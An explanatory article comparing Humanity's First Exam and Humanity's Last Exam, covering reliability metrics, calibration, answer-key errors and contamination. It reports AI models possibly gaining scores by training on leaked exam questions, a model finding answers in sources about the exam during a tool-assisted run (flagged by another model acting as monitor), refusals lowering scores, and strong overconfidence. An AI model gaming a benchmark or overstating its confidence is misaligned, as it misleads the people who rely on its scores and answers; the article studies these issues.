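# Humanity's First Exam and Humanity's Last Exam: dependable answers to easy questions against single answers to expert ones

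## The two exams and the choice of name

Humanity's First Exam (HFE) tests how dependably AI language models answer very easy questions. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026. It contains 544 questions, some text-only and some about a picture. A model earns credit only when it answers a question and three close variants correctly on every one of four tries. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which measures how often a model answers expert-level questions correctly in a single try. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that prepares AI training data, released HLE in January 2025 with 2,500 questions.

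*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the newer test, includes two of the test's questions. One is about a picture of coffee mugs: "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" (four). The other is about a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order (green, yellow, white, blue, blue). Models from more than one company get these wrong.

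The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) give a sample HLE question about hummingbirds in their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Hummingbirds have a pair of small oval bones in the sheet of tendon that attaches one of their tail muscles, and the question asks how many paired tendons such a bone supports. Other samples ask for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, according to recent research on one medieval tradition of pronouncing Hebrew, and for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script. The mug and hummingbird questions both have a number as the answer, which a grader can check in a second. But anyone who can see the picture can count the mugs, while answering the hummingbird question requires having studied bird anatomy.

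Nine researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Google Research wrote the HFE report, and Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions, hosts the test. HLE's questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most of the contributors were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

### How benchmarks work and how they wear out

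Both exams are benchmarks, which researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, a laboratory can compare this year's model with last year's, or its own with a rival's. The fixed tasks also limit how long a benchmark stays useful.

A test can stop being useful through saturation, when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This happened to Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), CAIS's own multiple-choice test of dozens of school and university subjects. Only a few years earlier, according to CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, AI systems had done no better on MMLU than random guessing. By the time the HLE paper was written, the leading models scored above 90 percent. At that level, a gap of a point or two between models may come as much from mistakes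 in the answer key as from differences in skill.

The other common problem is contamination, in which test questions or answers leak into a model's training data. A model that has already seen a question may be recalling the answer, and its score then no longer shows how it would do on a new one. An audit of MMLU, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), found 13.8 percent of the questions contaminated under a conservative detection rule, and two thirds in the worst-affected subject. Benchmark makers guard against this by keeping questions private. Before HLE existed, Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, said that some of its questions would stay private so that models could not answer from memory, as Deccan Herald (2024) reported. DeepMind went further and keeps 432 of HFE's 544 questions private, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First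 Exam to test AI reliability*, an article on the technology site GCN. DeepMind also runs the models without internet access.

Neither defence helps with a more basic problem. A language model does not always give the same answer to the same question. It builds its reply in small pieces and usually draws each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two attempts at a question can diverge at an early word and reach different answers. (An attempt is one fresh answer to one prompt; papers also call it a sample or a rollout.) Questions entered HLE only after leading models had failed them, yet leading models then got a few percent of the finished exam right. The Nature version of the HLE paper attributes this to "inherent noise in model inference". To measure that noise, a tester has to ask the same question more than once.

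Suppose a tester puts the mugs question to a model four times and gets the answers four, four, five, four. How good is the model at this question? Researchers have three usual ways of answering:

- Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is right. The estimate from these four attempts is 75 percent.
- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With k set at four the model passes, and it would have passed with three wrong answers too.
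- Pass^k, with a caret in place of the at sign, is the chance that all k attempts are right. With k at four the model fails, because of the one "five".

Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on how the answers are used. A programmer who can run ten candidate programs against a set of checks needs only one that works, so pass@k is a fair guide. When software reads thousands of delivery notes and nobody checks the results, pass^k comes closer to what its owner needs to know. Kelly and colleagues build on the all-attempts measure from Yao and colleagues (2024) by also applying it across variants of a question. A seed question and its three variants form a task family. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the model makes four attempts at each of the four prompts and earns credit for the family only if all 16 answers are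 right.

DeepMind's argument depends mainly on the difference between a model's capability ceiling, the hardest work it can do at least some of the time, and its reliability floor, how consistently it gets elementary tasks right. The two can differ widely even on the same questions. The five best models on HFE solve every family when one success is enough, but the best of them scores 7.6 points lower when every answer has to be right.

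### Where "Last" came from

Humanity's Last Exam, the older of the two, was named before its questions were collected. In mid-September 2024, CAIS and Scale AI issued a public call for the toughest questions anyone could put to an AI system. Reuters' *AI experts ready 'Humanity's Last Exam' to stump powerful tech* (2024) reported the name and the project's aims, which were to determine when expert-level AI has arrived and to stay relevant as models improved. The organisers had a new reason to hurry, because OpenAI's newest model had, according to CAIS, performed around the ceiling on all of the most popular benchmarks the week before.

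According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the project began with an even more dramatic title, "Last Stand", which the organisers later changed. The same article traces the project to a conversation between Hendrycks and Elon Musk. This is a second-hand account on a wiki, so the details deserve some caution, but a change to a milder title that kept the word "last" is believable.

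The word "Last" referred to a specific claim in the January 2025 preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented HLE as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Closed-ended means that each question has one short answer that a grader can check. The reasoning seems to be that once models can answer the hardest such questions that specialists can write, there will be little left to test with a harder exam in the same format. Phan and colleagues limited the claim themselves, writing that HLE might be the last academic exam that models need to take, but was far from the last benchmark for AI.

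Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledged that the name might seem melodramatic but defended it by citing the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought this was very likely the last general-knowledge benchmark that humans would both write and score. His forecast was about the end of human examiners, whereas the preprint by Phan and colleagues predicted the end of a format. Texas A&M (2026), the university of one of the contributors, reassured readers that the apocalyptic-sounding name does not imply the end of human relevance.

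When the paper came out in Nature in January 2026, it had a new, sober title, and the phrase about the "final" benchmark had become "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". The abstract still introduces the exam as Humanity's Last Exam, but the main text mentions that name only as the original meaning of HLE and then uses the abbreviation. In place of the preprint's line about the last academic exam, the organisers now write that they hope HLE will hasten a move towards more dynamic and open-ended tests. The article doesn't explain these changes. Journals tend to like plain titles, so the new one need not mean that the organisers had reconsidered their forecast. Still, they also warn in the article that models have often gone from near zero to near perfect on a benchmark in a short time, which would be awkward to say while calling HLE "final".

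By then the title Humanity's Last Exam had become a template. In June 2026, a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam adapted it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps instead of answering one question. DeepMind's variation, Humanity's First Exam, came five months later.

### The case for testing the floor

Kelly and colleagues argue that the failures HFE looks for have gone unnoticed because of how people design benchmarks. A designer who wants to rank the strongest models has no use for a question that all of them usually get right, so easy questions drop out and the remaining ones grow more specialised. The designer then scores a single attempt, or the best of several. A model that miscounts mugs one time in twenty loses no marks, because the benchmark leaves out such easy questions. Users who ask them are left puzzled about what the model is good for. Kelly and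 colleagues say that people can use a language model for automated workflows, urgent jobs and critical tasks only if they have high confidence that it will finish the job without failures.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't separate the effect of single-attempt scoring from the effect of hard questions. Single-attempt scoring can still reveal unreliability. If a model gets 97 percent of very easy questions right at one attempt each, its score already shows the 3 percent it missed. Repeating the questions shows whether the errors fall on the same few every time or occasionally on many. Unreliability is hidden mainly when the questions are hard. A wrong answer to the hummingbird question could come from ignorance or from a slip, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Ignorance is a poor explanation for a wrong answer to the mugs question, at least for a model that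 has just counted the mugs correctly. So the case for HFE rests at least as much on its easy questions as on its strict marking.

Kelly and colleagues claim only that, to their knowledge, no other benchmark had both repeated its questions and varied their wording for elementary tasks in text and pictures, though some had done one or the other. Humanity's Last Exam also limits its claims, stating that a high score alone would not suggest that a model can do autonomous research.

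The ceiling and the floor draw on an older idea. Kelly and colleagues call the mismatch between brilliant and foolish performances the "Jagged Frontier" and cite two sources for it. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the phrase in 2023, in an experiment that gave management consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The consultants did better with it on various ordinary consulting tasks but worse on one task that looked no harder, which the researchers had chosen because it was just beyond the model's abilities. The lesson was that people can't tell whether AI can do a task from how hard the task seems to them. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, made a similar point in 2024 under the name "jagged intelligence", noting that a model could solve complex mathematical problems and still rank 9.11 above 9.9. Both examples concern models that are now long out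 of date, and the report cites them for the idea. According to Rojas, Kaggle's announcement of HFE also used Karpathy's phrase.

The picture of a jagged frontier between the tasks a model can do and those it cannot fits HFE only in part. The top five models solve every one of HFE's families at least once, so they can do these tasks but sometimes fail at them. Kelly and colleagues make this one of their research questions, asking whether models fail because they lack the capability or because they do not use it consistently. A user who has learned which tasks a model cannot do can avoid them, but it is much harder to avoid an error that turns up on the fifth try at something that worked four times.

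### Why "First"

None of this explains the name, and DeepMind does not seem to have explained it either. The abstract and introduction of the technical report describe the ceiling, the floor and the jagged frontier but do not mention Humanity's Last Exam. Oran Kelly, the report's first author, announced the benchmark on Google's blog in *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), whose headline and summary are about testing reliability. The passages the press quoted from that post and from Kaggle's announcement are also about what the test measures.

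The explanation of the name comes from journalists. Rojas calls it "a deliberate counterpoint" to the earlier and much tougher test, but quotes nobody at Google saying so. Faisal writes that the name contrasts with HLE. In Sweden, Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), which an AI wrote and a human editor reviews, repeats the same reading from the German site The Decoder. These accounts should not count as separate evidence, since they all respond to one launch and to an allusion that any reader in the field would catch.

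HFE's title almost certainly alludes to HLE's, since the only difference is that "First" replaces "Last". The name Samuel Albanie also appears on both the HFE report and HLE's list of contributors. If that is one person, someone on DeepMind's team had helped to write the older exam. The purpose of the allusion has to be inferred, most plausibly from DeepMind's own argument. HLE is the best-known test of the ceiling of model ability, and reversing its title is a quick way to show that HFE tests the floor. "First" also suggests an order. Children sit easy exams before hard ones, so a reader may take the title to mean that a model ought to pass HFE before anybody makes much of its marks on HLE. That is a natural reading, but Google has not put it forward.

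A more cynical view is that the name is there to get attention, and there is considerable evidence for it. The title borrows the reputation of Humanity's Last Exam, and press coverage relied on the comparison. DeepMind also chose its questions partly for their effect on an audience. Every seed question had to meet what Kelly and colleagues call "Virality criteria". One of these, "Shock Value", requires that a failure look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics. The researchers probably considered the title's effect on an audience as well.

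The launch included a hackathon (a short public competition) on Kaggle. For three weeks, until 15 December 2026, anyone can submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The prizes total $50,000, which Rojas notes is in Kaggle merchandise, not cash. HLE recruited its authors in a similar way, with $500,000 in cash. Besides being good publicity, the contest can supply new questions as models learn to answer the old ones, and Google says it wants the community's help to keep the benchmark up to date. Rojas expects the winning entries to help shape later versions of the exam.

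The ranking counts against the cynical view that Google published the exam to advertise its own models. As Rojas (2026) pointed out in a second article, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came first and second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, did worse than Neon. This is decent evidence that nobody rigged the test for Google to win. It should not carry too much weight, though, because Google still did well. Both Gemini models finished well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model from its rival Anthropic. A company can also want attention for a benchmark its models don't win, because setting a widely used exam gives it some say in what the rest of the industry works on.

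The name "Humanity's First Exam" is probably both description and marketing, as "Humanity's Last Exam" was. "Last" was a forecast that could prove wrong, and about a year later the exam's makers left the forecast out of their paper but kept the name. "First" instead implies that anyone could be expected to get the questions right, which DeepMind had to check with human test-takers.

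## One attempt at expert questions: what Humanity's Last Exam shows

When the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tested leading models in early 2025, the best score on the full exam was 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2 percent using tools such as web search. The two scores are not fully comparable, partly because of the tools and partly because the organisers had picked questions that the early models got wrong.

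### How the organisers built the exam

Specialists sent in each question with its answer, a written solution, and their name and institution. The answer had to be short, acceptable to other experts in the field and hard to look up. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

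Before any human reviewed a question, several leading models tried it. A question with a written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports more than 70,000 attempts at this stage, from which about 13,000 questions went on to human review. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more options, to make lucky guesses rarer.

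Reviewers with graduate degrees read the questions in their own fields. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it, and about 6,000 candidate questions remained. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. They published part of it and kept another part private.

Phan and colleagues announced the exam on 23 January 2025 with 3,000 public questions, and the organisers then invited the public to report problems. They also used AI search tools to look for questions whose answers were easy to find online. Scale AI says people checked each suspect question by hand and replaced some of the rejected ones from a backup pool. The final public exam has 2,500 questions.

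Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Biology and medicine account for 11 percent, computer science and AI for 10, physics for 9, the humanities and social sciences for 9, chemistry for 7 and engineering for 4, with the remaining 9 percent in other subjects. About 14 percent of the questions require interpreting an image as well as text. Roughly a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer such as a number or a name.

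These formats let a computer do the marking. In the organisers' own tests, o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each final answer with the official one. It accepted equivalent forms, such as a fraction and a decimal. It marked only the final answer, so a model being tested could earn credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

The organisers acknowledge that the filtering kept the first scores very low. Multiple-choice questions make up 24 percent of the exam. If all of them had five options, a model that picked at random and left every other question blank would score about 4.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent despite its extensive knowledge, because the organisers had removed most of the questions on which that knowledge would have helped. They rightly warn readers not to make much of small changes near zero. An increase from 3 to 5 percent could come from slightly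 better luck on the multiple-choice questions.

### How confident the models were

The organisers also ask each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0 to 100 percent. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about half the time when it states 50 percent. The organisers measure the mismatch by root-mean-square calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups the answers by stated confidence and finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The tester then squares the gaps, averages the squares (giving larger groups more weight) and takes the square root.

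Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90 percent confidence on 50 of them but gets only 5 (10 percent) right. It states 60 percent confidence on the other 50 and gets 10 (20 percent) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 80 and 40 percentage points. Their squares, 6,400 and 1,600, average 4,000, and the square root of that is about 63, so the model's calibration error is about 63 percent. This is higher than the plain average of the gaps, 60, because squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

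GPT-4o's calibration error on HLE was 89 percent. Since it got only 2.7 percent of the questions right, it must have stated very high confidence in most of its wrong answers. OpenAI's o1 had an error of 83 percent. Newer models did better, and higher accuracy was not the only reason. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much less overconfident than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a calibration error of 50 percent compared with 72 percent, though their accuracy was similar, at 25.3 and 21.6 percent.

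The early figures probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence, though, because of how the organisers chose the questions. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 100 questions with 80 percent confidence will get 80 right. Suppose the organisers discard those 80 and build an exam from the 20 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it will state 80 percent confidence and get nothing right, which is a calibration error of 80 percent. This matters most for the models that the organisers used to filter the questions. Later models had no part in the filtering, although they may share some of the same mistakes, so GPT-5's calibration error of 50 percent is better evidence of overconfidence than GPT-4o's 89 percent.

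HLE requires an answer to every question, so a calibration score also doesn't show whether a model would decline to answer when unsure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a variant called HLE-MultiChoice, which takes the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions and adds an option to decline. Declining is closer to what a user would want from a model that doesn't know the answer.

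### Scores with and without tools

The table gives scores on the full exam. The HLE organisers ran the 2025 tests, in which models worked without tools, and Anthropic ran the 2026 tests on its own models.

| Date | Model | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 2.7% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | 4.1% |
| Early 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | No | 4.6% |
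| Early 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | No | 8.0% |
| Later in 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | 7.8% |
| Later in 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No | 21.6% |
| Later in 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 25.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No | 56.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Yes | 64.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Yes | 74.2% |

The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5 percent in the organisers' tests, slightly above o1, but it took only the text questions because it could not read images.

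The 74.2 percent comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model used tools, which may account for part of its gain over o1's 8 percent. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with and without tools, and they added 7.9 points. Even without tools, the best score in the table rose from 8 percent to 56.8 percent in a little over a year.

Tools also change what the exam tests. According to Hugo Bowne's website, which summarizes Anthropic's report, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also condense its earlier work when it ran long, and use up to 3 million tokens in all (a token is a word or part of a word). A model without tools has to rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out, but one with these tools can look up an obscure fact, so a question about it becomes partly a test of searching.

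Web access also lets a model find the exam itself, so Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE. Another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, read all the transcripts and flagged any in which Mythos Preview seemed to have found an answer in a source about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the blocklist being fairly complete and on one Claude model detecting when another has found an answer this way.

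Some developers think results with tools deserve more attention. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which appears to come from the video-call company Zoom, criticises Scale AI's official ranking for leaving tools out. It also says that leading chatbots give wrong answers when a user asks for the record score on HLE. A company that builds systems with tools has an interest in such a ranking, but its complaint about confusion is reasonable, because a record on HLE means little unless readers know whether the model could search the web.

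Refusals can also lower a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 53 percent when Artificial Analysis tested it, despite refusing 9 percent of the questions. The refusals may have come from Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable models. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, Fable 5 was right on about 58 percent of the questions it answered. There is a case for counting refusals as failures, because a refusal doesn't help the user even if the model could have answered. But a score that includes them is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

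Models also do better when they write out more reasoning before they answer, up to a point. Humanity's Last Exam sorted several models' answers by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. The paper takes the fall as a sign that a larger reasoning budget isn't always best. That may be right, but models probably also write the most on the questions they find hardest. The very long answers could be less accurate because the questions are harder, in which case cutting them short would not help.

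Phan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that models could plausibly pass 50 percent by the end of that year. GPT-5 reached only half that score without tools, but Mythos Preview had passed 50 percent by April 2026. The forecast was at most a few months early, which is good for a prediction made when the top score was 8 percent.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The score measures agreement with the official answers, some of which are wrong. HLE is more exposed to this problem than an ordinary exam because its organisers filtered out questions that AI models could answer. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter as too hard for AI.

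A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong official answers, and the models can solve 80 percent of the sound ones. The filter removes 776 sound questions and leaves 194. All 30 faulty questions remain, because no model gives the wrong answer that is marked as correct. The share of faulty questions rises from 3 percent to about 13 percent. Human reviewers then have to find them, in subjects so specialised that few people can check an answer quickly.

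FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for scientific research, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used its own literature-searching AI to compare the official answers with published research, and human experts then checked a sample. FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29 percent of the answers, with a margin of error of just under 4 points. It partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

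One of the questions it criticised is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting less than about a thousandth of a second. Calculations suggest that oganesson would be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so calling it a noble gas is also doubtful. Models get the question wrong mostly because it is a trick question.

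FutureHouse stood to gain from the audit, which advertised its search tool. A conflict with one published paper also doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since papers disagree with each other. But HLE's organisers accepted much of the criticism. They had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions again and put the rate of disagreement with the official answers at about 18 percent. That is well below FutureHouse's figure, but still high for an answer key. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep revising.

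The effect on the whole exam depends on the other subjects. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18 percent of HLE. If between 18 and 29 percent of the exam's own answers in those subjects are wrong, those errors affect about 3 to 5 percent of the whole exam. Mathematics may have fewer errors, because a reader can check a proof without searching the literature, though checking an advanced proof is slow. Errors on this scale hardly mattered when the best models scored 8 percent, but they matter much more at 74 percent, because they may make up a noticeable part of the answers still marked wrong.

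Errors in the official answers also put a rough limit on honest scores. If 5 percent of those answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95 percent. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. It might do so because it learned from the same mistaken source as the contributor, but a model that did it often would probably have seen the key.

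### HLE-Diamond

CAIS and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in October, when it updated its index for ranking models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 64 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 got 60 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got 37 percent, the highest score among open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights but was about to.

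According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the models have no tools and make one attempt at each question, and another language model checks the answers. Opus 5.5's 68 percent is therefore a closed-book result, but it isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 56.8 percent because the questions differ. Even if the models stay the same, removing faulty questions should raise scores and removing easy ones should lower them.

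Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78 percent of the questions right in the reasoning half of the exam. In the knowledge half, Opus 5.5 got 58 percent and GPT-6 Astra got 50 percent, so Opus 5.5's whole lead came from that half. This may also explain why tools help on the original exam. A model can sometimes look up an obscure fact it lacks, but web search helps less with a long piece of reasoning.

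For anyone choosing a model, the gap between 58 and 50 percent may matter less than it seems. Few people need a model to recall how many tendons a hummingbird's bone supports, and a model with a search engine can look that up. The equal scores on reasoning probably better reflect what most users would notice.

### Training for the test

The public questions and answers have been online since January 2025, so developers could have raised their scores by training for the exam. In their table of results, the organisers list models released after the exam separately because their developers had access to the questions.

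Training for the test could mean several things. The training data may contain the exam's own questions and answers, which is ordinary contamination. A developer may also have trained the model on thousands of similar questions, all with short answers that a computer can check. A model trained this way does get better at such questions, but the improvement may not carry over to work where nobody has defined the problem in advance. A developer may also use more computation on the exam than an ordinary user would pay for, so the published score applies to a product that few people use.

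The private questions were meant to show whether models had memorised the public ones. If a model scored 70 percent on the public set and 50 percent on a private set of equal difficulty, memorisation would be the natural explanation. The main results in the Nature article do not include such a comparison, which would be the most useful addition the organisers could make.

Other private tests give some indirect evidence. One of them, CritPt v2, consists of research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis removed the problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts and uses the remaining 40. With a tool for running code, GPT-6 Astra solved 72 percent of these and Opus 5.5 solved 61 percent. Memorising HLE would not have helped them. The models evidently can answer very hard academic questions that they have not seen, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of the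 rise from 8 percent to more than 50. They could still explain some of it, and even a small leak could produce a lead of a few points over a rival.

GPT-6 Astra leads on the private physics test and Opus 5.5 on the public HLE-Diamond. These results show why a ranking should not depend on one exam, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic trained for HLE, because the tests differ in subject and in the tools allowed. Artificial Analysis had already given more weight to tests with held-out questions in September 2026, explicitly to prevent gaming. In October it said that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 percent of its index; HLE-Diamond is in the other 40 percent.

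### What a high score supports

The organisers write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and cutting-edge scientific knowledge. It would not by itself suggest that a model can do autonomous research or has reached artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities).

"Expert-level" on HLE means comparable to hundreds of specialists, each answering questions in their own field. No human expert could answer most of the exam, since a specialist in bird anatomy is unlikely to read Palmyrene script as well. A model that scores 70 percent has a much wider range than any person, but it may still know less than the specialist in any given field. Because 41 percent of the questions are in mathematics, its total score is also weak evidence of its ability in, for example, chemistry.

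HLE's format limits what it can show about research ability, because somebody has already chosen each question, made sure that it has an answer and written the solution. Researchers have to do those things themselves, and they spend much of their time working out which questions are worth asking. Models can now do some of that work too. Kelly and colleagues open their report on Humanity's First Exam (HFE) with the formally verified progress that AI made in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Results like that are the evidence for research ability, whether or not the models have been tested on HLE, and a high HLE score would not replace them.

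A model that scores 68 percent on HLE-Diamond without tools cannot just be repeating popular science articles, unless it has memorised the test. That is a good reason for somebody with a hard technical question to try the model, if they can check the answer.

The score on Humanity's Last Exam is a much weaker reason to trust an answer that nobody will check, even apart from the 32 percent of questions the model got wrong. With one attempt per question, the tester cannot know whether the model would give the same answer again. Take two imaginary models that each score about 60 percent on the 2,500 questions. Model A always gets the same 1,500 right and the other 1,000 wrong. Model B has a 60 percent chance of getting any question right, so it may get a question right today and miss it tomorrow, but a tester who runs the exam only once can't distinguish it from Model A.

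A second run would tell the two models apart, but only if the tester compared the answers question by question. Model A would get the same 1,500 right both times. Model B would get about 900 right both times, about 1,200 right once and about 400 wrong both times. Its total would normally stay within 2 points of 60 percent, because good and bad luck nearly cancel out over so many questions. A steady total on HLE therefore doesn't show that the individual answers are steady.

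The organisers' published margins of error don't help with this either. GPT-5's score is 25.3 percent, give or take 1.7 points. That margin describes how accurate the average is, and it would be the same for models like A and B. Repeating a test also doesn't help if the tester reports only the average. Artificial Analysis has models attempt each of its 40 physics problems five times, which makes the average more precise, but the published score is still pass@1.

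Real models are probably somewhere between A and B, with some questions they always get right, some they never do, and some they get right only some of the time. The last group matters most to a user who asks once and acts on the answer.

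## The probability of being right every time

Asking a model the same question several times produces a tally of right and wrong answers. The same tally can give a score of 100 percent or 33 percent, depending on the measure.

### Turning a tally into a score

Suppose a model answers one question six times and gets five right. Its pass@1 is five sixths, or 83 percent. To estimate pass@4 and pass^4, the tester looks at all 15 possible sets of four answers from the six. Every set contains at least one right answer, because only one of the six is wrong, so pass@4 is 100 percent. Only five of the sets contain four right answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent.

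The same counting works for any number of attempts. Write n for the number of attempts, c for the number that are right, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a (zero if b is larger than a). The estimates are then:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n − c, k) counts the sets of k answers with no right answer, and C(c, k) counts the sets with only right answers. The tester calculates the estimate for each question and averages the results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k and its estimator in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents.

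Raising the observed accuracy to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average. In the example, five sixths to the fourth power is 48 percent, well above 33 percent. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly and is asked twice, it gets both right a quarter of the time, one right half the time and none right a quarter of the time. Squaring the observed accuracy gives 100, 25 and 0 percent in those cases, for a weighted average of 37.5 percent, but the true chance of two right answers is 25 percent. The counting formula gives 100, 0 and 0 percent, for a weighted average of exactly 25 percent.

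The formula gives zero whenever a model has fewer than k successes, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a test of business tasks called Thinkingbox, plots the shortcut while acknowledging its bias. The formula also needs at least k attempts per question. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, addressed the case where a tester can't run that many. They fitted a curve to how success rates vary across questions and used it to predict longer runs. With 10 attempts per question, their average error in predicting 60 straight successes was 4.9 points, compared with 12 for the shortcut. They still recommend the counting formula when there are enough attempts. In Humanity's First Exam (HFE), n and k are both four, so each prompt either passes or fails.

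Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k is too noisy for ranking models, especially when k is close to the number of attempts. They would replace it with a Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and adjusts as answers come in. A model with c right answers out of n gets (c + 1)/(n + 2), so four out of four gives five sixths. The method also gives a margin of error, and they advise against declaring a winner when two models' margins overlap. On problems from one mathematics contest, the Bayesian ranking of 11 models settled after about 44 attempts per problem on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. Pass^k also settled more slowly than the Bayesian estimate.

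They are right about the noise, which matters when comparing models on a few dozen questions. But the comparison favours their method, because it treats the ranking by average accuracy over 80 attempts as correct, and the Bayesian estimate always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Pass^k measures something else and ought to separate two models that have the same average accuracy but differ in consistency. The complaint that pass@k lacks a simple margin of error is also weaker now, because Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive exact formulas for the sampling variance of both pass@k and pass^k in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

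### Many steps in a row

The arithmetic of repeated success also applies within a single job. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 50 steps, each with a 98 percent chance of success, and one failure ruins the job. If the result of one step doesn't change the odds of another, the chance of finishing is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance of finishing falls below half at 69 steps. To finish 50 steps nine times out of ten, the agent needs about 99.8 percent per step, which looks nearly the same as 98 percent on a single-attempt test.

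Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied this idea to long tasks. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of work (measured by how long a human would need), its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete 80 percent of tasks lasting about 19 minutes. In 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that the usual success curves can't show a decline either, because the overall curve can flatten in the same way if some tasks are harder than others, even when the risk within each task stays constant.

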